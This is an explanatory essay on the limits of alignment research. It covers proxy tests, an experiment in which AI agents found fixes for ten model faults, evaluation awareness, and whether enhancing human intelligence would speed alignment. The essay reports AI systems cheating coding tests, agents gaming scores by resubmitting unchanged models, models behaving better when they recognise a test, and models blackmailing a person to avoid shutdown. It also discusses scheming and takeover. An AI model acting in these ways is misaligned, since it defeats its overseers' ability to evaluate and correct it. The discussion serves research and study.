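Alignment researchers most need to know whether a highly capable system will behave well once people rely on it and it has the power to do serious harm. They can't give a system that power just to see what it does, so they use proxy tests. They put current models into invented situations that tempt them to lie or cheat, study weaker models trained to have a known flaw, and look for warning signs inside models' networks.

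In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute ask how much such evidence can prove. They examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and each generation helps to show that the next is safe. This requires estimating the probability that the new system is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

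Tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task has a clear standard of success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met it, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such standard, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because neither reviewers nor an AI trained on their approval will notice the mistakes.

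Deciding what a proxy test implies about real behaviour is a task of this kind. If researchers train a small model to lie about its goals and find a way to detect the lying, someone still has to judge whether the method would work on a far more capable model that had learned to lie in some other way. Research on making models more capable has less of this problem, because researchers can usually measure what they want to improve.

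Combining many pieces of evidence is also imprecise, because the pieces may share a flaw. In an invented example, a system has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten tests catches a scheming system half the time and never flags an honest one. If the tests are independent, a system that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption and can't catch anything, a system that passes them has about a 9% chance of scheming, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

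Other sciences make errors of judgement and usually recover from them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. The delay did little harm. But in alignment research, an over-optimistic safety estimate may come to light through the release of a misaligned system, which could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the field can't rely on trial and error to correct its most important judgements.

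They expect AI systems doing research to make errors that are harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model may share blind spots, and together they produce more work than anyone can read. AI systems may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

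Current models make errors of this general sort. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. People can still easily catch most such behaviour, so the claim that future errors will escape notice is a prediction. The argument about shared flaws doesn't depend on that prediction and also applies to human researchers.

### Ten faults with a score

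An August 2026 experiment shows how fast alignment research can go when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten known faults in small AI models. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was on one of its fellowships, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

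For each fault, five agents worked side by side for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of published methods that other agents had written. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It then read what the other agents had posted and tried again. The rules forbade using test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and another AI model checked each agent's code before it could run.

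The score came from three to five tests of each fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the new method covered:

**share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)**

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root, so a method that failed to improve on any one test scored zero overall. The results for each fault appear in another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*:

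| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model used to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the scoring instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Says things it has shown it knows are false, under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
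| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes about them | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
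| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

High scores on the tests the agents were optimising for would prove little by themselves, so Chen and colleagues kept back one test for each fault. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to larger models. In open-ended conversations, where another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every fault. When agents optimised for a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

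The drawbacks were mostly side effects. The retrained models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100. These methods still passed the experiment's check on general ability because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Some agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. They did not report any of the 39 as the best method for its fault.

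### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented and scored in the same way.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

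Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. The people submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents had roughly 150 attempts and learned from each. The agents' best score was also partly luck, because it was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. People might have fixed those ideas if they could have tried again. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas.

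A second comparison was fairer. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and let the agents improve on them. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. When agents can make many attempts and score them reliably, a good starting idea seems to matter little, because they soon find something as good. But people chose the faults and the tests, and the experiment didn't measure how well agents would choose them.

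In drug-screening terms, the agents made progress mainly by trying more candidates against a test that was good enough to guide them. The experiment does not show how well that test predicts the behaviour people ultimately care about. Chen and colleagues call their tests "only proxies" for misbehaviour in use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. Scores on the public tests rose along with scores in the open-ended conversations, but that compares one proxy with another, much as drug companies check cell tests against mice.

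They had also picked faults that suited the method. Each needed several usable tests, a model that visibly failed them and results within about half an hour. The team set these conditions to select crisp tasks, because Bowkis and colleagues' warning applies to work that people can't reliably judge. Some of the most worrying failures might be too new or too rare to have a test, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve.

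Alignment experiments could also become much slower. With 30-minute training runs, one graphics processor can try up to 48 methods a day. Chen and colleagues think that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. If each trial took three days, the same processor could run only about two a week. Alignment research would still progress, but perhaps more slowly than research on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

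In an early attempt at a harder case, they used Claude Sonnet 5 agents to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents were optimising for scores on that same kind of audit, so this score is weaker evidence than the results on hidden tests in the main experiment.

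### Models that recognise a test

A proxy test is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests. A later model that recognised more tests would look safer even if nothing else had changed.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding information from users. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the drop. For it to explain the whole drop, the retrained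 model would have had to recognize that it was being tested, and behave well as a result, in about 97% of the tests it would otherwise have failed.

Newer evidence from Anthropic is more reassuring. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that the company found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After Anthropic removed the data, the finished model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. If it had behaved well mostly because it knew it was being tested, one would expect it to misbehave more. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks recognition has had some effect, but a minor one compared with the company's progress.

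This is one model from one company, and other changes made before its release may have improved its behaviour. Leike does not claim the same for other companies' models. Researchers also have only imperfect ways to measure whether a model recognises a test, such as reading its reasoning or looking for signs inside the network, and a model could recognise a test without either method detecting it. Chen and colleagues treated recognition as a side effect to guard against, and in their work on larger models they rejected methods that increased it.

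None of these studies measures predictive validity directly, which would require comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. Companies can make that comparison for common faults, such as false claims or flattery, because millions of people use the models every day, but not for rare, deliberate deception that a model attempts only when the stakes are high. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, since this takes the same skill at noticing odd details that helps with other tasks. It is therefore plausible that alignment tests are losing predictive validity, but these studies don't establish it.

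### Are alignment tests like disease models?

Scannell and Bosley suspect that drug research abandoned its best disease models because those models had succeeded, and something similar may be happening in alignment research. In 2025 several AI models would blackmail a person in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at such behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards its models' blackmail rate was essentially zero, according to Leike. Once every new model passes a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell which training method is better.

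The public tests that Chen and colleagues used have the same weakness. They chose models that still did badly on the tests, and they warn that researchers will need new tests as models improve. If researchers keep fixing the faults that are easy to measure, the remaining faults will increasingly be the ones with poor tests.

In other ways, alignment ideas are harder to test than drugs. An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, which a mouse can't do. Each new AI model may also behave differently from the last, so researchers have to check again that their tests apply, whereas human biology stays the same and a good disease model remains good. Drug companies eventually find out whether a drug works by giving it to patients, starting with a few people under close supervision. A trial of an AI system able to seize control can't start small in this way, because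 a single failure might be irreversible.

Alignment researchers also have advantages over drug researchers. With today's models, they can test the same system that people will use, whereas drugs are often tested first in animals. They can repeat a scenario hundreds of times and change one detail to see its effect. They can also plant a flaw in a model and check whether a test finds it, similar to running drugs of known toxicity through a laboratory test. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues that examined whether auditing methods could uncover objectives hidden in language models. Such studies can reveal a bad test, but passing is weaker evidence that a test works, because a flaw that arises naturally may be harder to find than a planted one.

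### The case for optimism

In early 2025, companies were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. The resulting models cheated on coding tests and lied, and Leike feared that more of this training would make the problem worse. Instead, automated audits found that Anthropic's models released in September and November 2025 behaved much better than those released in May, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. He says the most important lesson is that simple changes to training work well.

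He also thinks people set the goal too high. Researchers only need to build a system they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that system can then work on aligning a superintelligence. They could check its work because it would be at a human level and in their own field. Many parts of alignment research already have usable measures. Where judgement about research directions remains scarce, he suggests letting AI agents try many things and filtering the results afterwards.

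Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives another reason for hope. Companies have improved their models through many successive versions, so researchers have been able to correct mistakes instead of having to succeed on the first attempt. This feedback between generations partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, but it works only if each generation's mistakes are noticeable and small enough to survive.

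Leike accepts that current work is on "easy mode", because people can still understand what the models do. He expects that with much more capable models, researchers would be improving a score on a test they couldn't inspect and didn't fully trust. He also reports little progress on difficult fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work on them. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

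Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world given a real chance, but he argues that empirical research often predicts situations nobody has observed. For example, someone who knows Bob well can hand him a butcher's knife, confident that he won't stab them. The comparison is persuasive for people, whose behaviour with knives has a long record, but weaker for a new kind of system that may have reason to behave well until it has a chance to take over. Carlsmith himself calls AI systems that subvert their tests a crucial problem.

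Carlsmith expects the fast part of alignment research, which experiments or proofs can check, to help with what he calls conceptual research. This includes work such as developing safety strategies, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Experiments could show which ways of evaluating such work are reliable. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to arrive at the right answers. Success would show that people can get sound work from an AI on questions they can't judge alone. Carlsmith concedes that this is harder to try in philosophy or long-range forecasting, which are closer to conceptual alignment research, because there is often no agreed answer to compare with.

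## Would abler researchers speed up alignment?

People who want to raise human intelligence expect it to help most with the alignment questions that experiments can't settle, where they think sound judgement and good ideas are scarcer than staff.

### The case for ability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers with alchemists. Alchemists repeatedly mistook their belief that they could turn lead into gold for knowledge of how to do it, though the two ought to feel different. Their mistakes did little harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistaken theory of alignment would be fatal.

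They hope that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might catch themselves rationalising and stop believing in clever ideas that fail, until "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a little evidence, long before satellites showed that clocks in orbit run at a different rate. Yudkowsky doesn't say how enhanced people would solve alignment. He thinks a group that still needed hints from him would need more enhancement first.

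Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, puts more weight on missing ideas. He points out that nobody knows how to build an aligned AI, how to stop AI progress for good, or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build such systems for a century. In a 2026 *FAQ* he calls alignment "bottlenecked on really insightful creative careful thinking, not on money or other resources". He used to work on alignment and regrets not switching to enhancement a decade ago.

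In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), tsvibt also sets a target of many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. About one person in a billion is six above, or perhaps eight people alive today. Seven above is about one in a trillion, so probably no such person has ever lived. If he is right that alignment needs such people, the record of drug research or chips is little guide to what they could do, because probably no field has ever employed one.

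This rarity also makes the target hard to interpret. Ability tests rank people against one another, and at seven standard deviations there is nobody to rank. The score measures only how rare such a person would be, so any claim about what they could solve is a guess.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

Soares also argues for rare talent over more staff on the grounds that alignment researchers do not "stack." He says each follows a private intuition about the problem, so adding people shortens the work very little.

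Suppose that solving alignment takes 40 years of thought. Ten people who can divide the work finish in four years. But if one person has to work out the whole solution, ten people working separately still need 40 years each, and adding people only raises the chance that one of them has the right intuition. If far more capable AI arrives in 15 years, even a thousand such people finish too late, while one person who thinks three times as fast finishes in just over 13.

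This is a plausible description of some theoretical work, but researchers' efforts can fail to combine for other reasons. For example, two of the academic groups that lost to the first AlphaFold didn't combine their work because they were competing.

Intuitions may also stay private because there is no test for them. Mathematicians build on theorems by people whose way of thinking they don't share, because they can check the proofs. The AI agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues built on one another's methods, each of which had a score. An alignment theorist who can't show a colleague that an idea works can only hope that the colleague finds it convincing. If that is why researchers' contributions don't accumulate, a better way of checking ideas would let ordinary researchers build on one another's work, and the argument for rare talent would be much weaker.

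### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post with the latest count, estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time staff in 67 organisations. An earlier version estimated about 300 for 2022. Non-technical staff, in areas such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500 over the same period. The best-fitting growth rate for technical staff since 2010 was 21% a year, which doubles their number roughly every three and a half years.

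These figures are rough, because the post's author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The guesses for the largest companies (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI) look low, and the author admits to missing some staff who work on safety only part of the time. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the numbers for past years, and inferred that the current count may be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people.

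The estimated growth rate is probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it was founded. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010 and the whole field about 50 people in 2015, though a reader who was there remembers at most 30 in 2015. If 30 is right, the field grew 20-fold in ten years, or about 35% a year. Another reader put the growth of research on AI capabilities at 30% to 40% a year, so it isn't clear that safety research has been falling behind in relative terms.

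The mix of work matters for Soares's argument. The post lists only eight people in active organisations devoted to "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of goal-directed minds, and four more at an organisation doing other theory, together about 2% of the total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, appears with ten people and a closing date of 2024, and again in the other table as an advocacy group. Other categories surely include some theorists. Still, nearly all the growth has been in empirical work, and nobody has tried hiring hundreds of people to do the kind of research that supposedly doesn't go faster with more people.

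### Nothing to divide by

A productivity curve also needs a measure of output, and alignment has no agreed one, whereas drug research has approvals and chips have transistor counts. Counting alignment papers would mostly measure effort. Tests become less useful as models improve. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap closed, but that share is measured from each model's own baseline, so closing 60% of the gap on this year's model and 60% on next year's aren't equal amounts of progress.

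Experts can reach opposite conclusions about the same years of alignment research, depending on how they define output. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people have made very little progress on alignment, while Anthropic's Leike sees large falls in how often models misbehave. The field has been extremely productive if output means reducing the rate at which models blackmail people in test scenarios, but output may be close to zero if it means justified confidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

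Research effort is also getting harder to count. AI agents that run experiments add effort without adding researchers, so head counts will become a less accurate measure each year. Nobody can draw an Eroom-style curve for alignment, and people who say the field has slowed down or sped up are using their own measures.

### The case that something else is scarce

The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that institutional barriers, rather than ability, limit alignment research. It disputes what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate this research, which holds that ability is the limit and that progress will therefore speed up as AI becomes more capable and dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

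*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) describes one such barrier. It discusses a plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. The post argues that for this to work, an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility at every step, and somebody involved has to see it as their job to think hard about whether one is needed. Hiring abler researchers does not make a company willing to pause.

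This objection applies less directly to enhancing researchers than to automating research. Yudkowsky and Soares also put an institutional change first, a halt to frontier AI development. The dispute is over what would hold back research after a halt.

Enhanced researchers might have nothing suitable to study. Even some people who admire Yudkowsky's research programme blame its slow progress partly on the lack of any superintelligence to examine. Enhanced researchers would then be like particle physicists waiting for a collider. The halt would make this worse, because no models more capable than today's would appear while it lasted. The researchers could still study today's models, which would give them much more to work with than alignment researchers had in 2015.

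Others think the difficulty lies in human supervision. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five weak points: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and difficulty checking work beyond one's expertise. Greater ability should help with the last two, and perhaps with bias. It would do little about contested values, or about AI systems producing more behaviour than people have time to watch. Many of the judgements also come from people who rate or oversee AI systems, and enhancing a few hundred researchers would not improve those people's judgement.

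A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog goes further. It argues that, for systems at about the level of human experts, many largely independent lines of defence can remove nearly all the risk of unwittingly deploying a misaligned one "even without further breakthroughs". If so, the near-term work needs effort and care more than genius. But the argument depends heavily on the defences being independent, and shared flaws would make them less so. It also covers only early systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence, so both could be right.

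### A missing concept or a missing measurement?

Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker in conceptual research, which includes some alignment research, than in fields with experiments or proofs.

Philosophy's weak record is awkward for the claim that abler researchers would speed up alignment. Extremely able people have worked on philosophy for more than two thousand years, and they still disagree about most of its central questions. Ability within the normal human range doesn't seem to be enough where nobody can check an answer. Defenders of the claim have to argue that enhanced people would be different in kind.

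But concepts and measurements are harder to separate than this suggests. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay points out that experiments often mislead because of an assumption so natural that the scientists don't notice making it. Finding that assumption is conceptual work that ordinary science depends on. The reader expects that some empirical alignment papers don't measure what their authors think they do, but doesn't know which ones. If that is common, a better theorist would improve the tests, and better tests produce some of the largest gains in the model of drug screening.

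### Can thought replace a test?

Einstein is a weaker example than he seems of ability making up for a lack of evidence. In 1915 he could check general relativity against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known for decades drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. His equations gave the missing amount with nothing to adjust, and photographs of an eclipse supported him four years later. He then spent about thirty years looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, without good measurements to guide him, and failed. He was older by then, and one career is a small sample, but it suggests that ability helps researchers make more of the evidence they have and doesn't remove the need for it.

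Alignment researchers have some evidence, because they can study today's models in great detail. But they have no existing observation that a theory of superintelligence would have to get right, as general relativity had to get Mercury's orbit right.

Even if enhanced researchers found a solution, everyone else would have to decide whether to believe them. Mochizuki's ability did not settle the dispute over his claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Enhanced researchers could earn trust by predicting the results of experiments before anyone ran them. Successful predictions would show good judgement about ordinary systems but, like every proxy test in alignment, would leave open whether that judgement carries over to a superintelligence.

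### Working against a deadline

Alignment researchers may have to finish before far more capable systems exist, whereas drug companies and fusion physicists could run decades late without doing anything irreversible. If so, even a very good input would not help alignment if it arrived too late.

Enhancing human intelligence would be slow. tsvibt favours changing the genome from which a child develops, and thinks geneticists already know enough about which variants are associated with high intelligence. The main obstacle is that nobody can reliably give an edited cell the chemical settings it needs to develop into a healthy baby. Once that is solved, the children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, he says. A reader commenting on *New cause area*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows 20 to 25 years before such a child becomes an active researcher. If the biology took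 only five years, the first of them would start work between about 2051 and 2056. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have years or decades to work after that.

Enhancing adults sounds faster but has its own problems. By tsvibt's estimates, editing genes in an adult brain might add two or three standard deviations at best, and brain implants would need over a million connections, while current ones have fewer than ten thousand. Enhancement research, like drug research, also has slow tests. According to the *FAQ*, scientists would wait a year for one data point after trying something on a volunteer, and animals are little use because there is no good way to compare their intelligence with ours. The *FAQ* therefore predicts that adult methods will take decades unless someone funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

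He prefers genetics because billions of living people already show which variants matter, so the full result needs no long trial. That may be too optimistic about the extremes, since those people show only what happens within the normal range, and none is seven standard deviations above average.

His answer to the deadline uses the language of risk. He means by artificial general intelligence (AGI) a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that someone builds one. If enhancement saves the world in year 40 instead of year 50, it removes the chance that AGI arrives in between. The *FAQ* works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and the same sum gives the other rows:

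| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI by year 25 | No AGI by year 40 | Risk removed by finishing in year 40, not year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 45% | 8 points |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 5 points |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

Cutting the risk of extinction by a percentage point or more is a great deal if the work is cheap and neglected, as he says. But the figures in the last column are for the case where the enhanced researchers are certain to succeed. If they have a one-in-five chance, the figures shrink to a fifth. The table also shows how much the plan depends on a halt. Cutting the yearly chance from 10% to 2% raises the odds of reaching year 40 from 1.5% to 45%, about 30-fold, while speeding up enhancement by ten years without a halt adds one point.

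The *FAQ* expresses doubt that anyone should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. It attributes most of current systems' skill to imitating the written record of human thinking, and holds that they have little fluid intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that account poorly, because a model that only imitated would be unlikely to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Industry forecasts are much shorter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but if he is right, a child conceived this year would be only one year old by then, too young to help with alignment.

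One commenter on Tsvi's overview, who worked on enhancement for several years before moving to alignment, wrote that genetic engineering could do a lot over several generations but that there is nowhere near enough time. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would need too much restraint from AI developers. He would rather aim for AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, because people are slow and scarce and AI labour can grow quickly. He adds that anyone who thinks such systems could not solve alignment needs a reason to expect enhanced people to do better. Supporters of enhancement reply that they want people well above today's best, and that they expect those people to share ordinary human motives, whereas an AI doing the research might be scheming.

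Abler people might also join the companies building AI. tsvibt answers that extra thinking helps alignment more than capabilities, because capabilities research can learn from its failures. He also expects cleverer developers to see the danger sooner. But many very able people work on frontier AI, and some of them say it could kill everyone, so seeing the danger does not always stop people from building it. His second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), lists ways enhancement might do harm.

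### What each side should expect to see

| Suspected limit | What should happen if this is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to find the right ideas | A few people supply most of the ideas that others build on. AI systems strong enough to solve old mathematical problems also make headway on the theory of alignment. | The quality of the starting idea mattered little on faults with a score. Theory has had few people. |
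| Tests | Progress jumps when a new test or a more capable model arrives, whoever is working at the time. Able people go on disagreeing where there is no test. | Fast progress on measurable faults, little on fuzzy tasks. |
| Institutions | Companies leave known safety methods unused. The same researchers achieve more when they gain time or authority. | No controlled comparison. |

The middle row best fits what has happened. The top row could still be right, because a field can look limited by its tests when it lacks people able to invent better ones.

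Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about judgement would be the easiest to check. Someone could ask a few hundred alignment researchers to predict the results of experiments before they are run, and to say how sure they are. If the ablest are clearly better at knowing when they are right, that would be some reason to expect still better judgement from people abler than them. If confidence is equally unreliable at every level of ability, there would be little reason to expect it to become reliable a step or two past Einstein.
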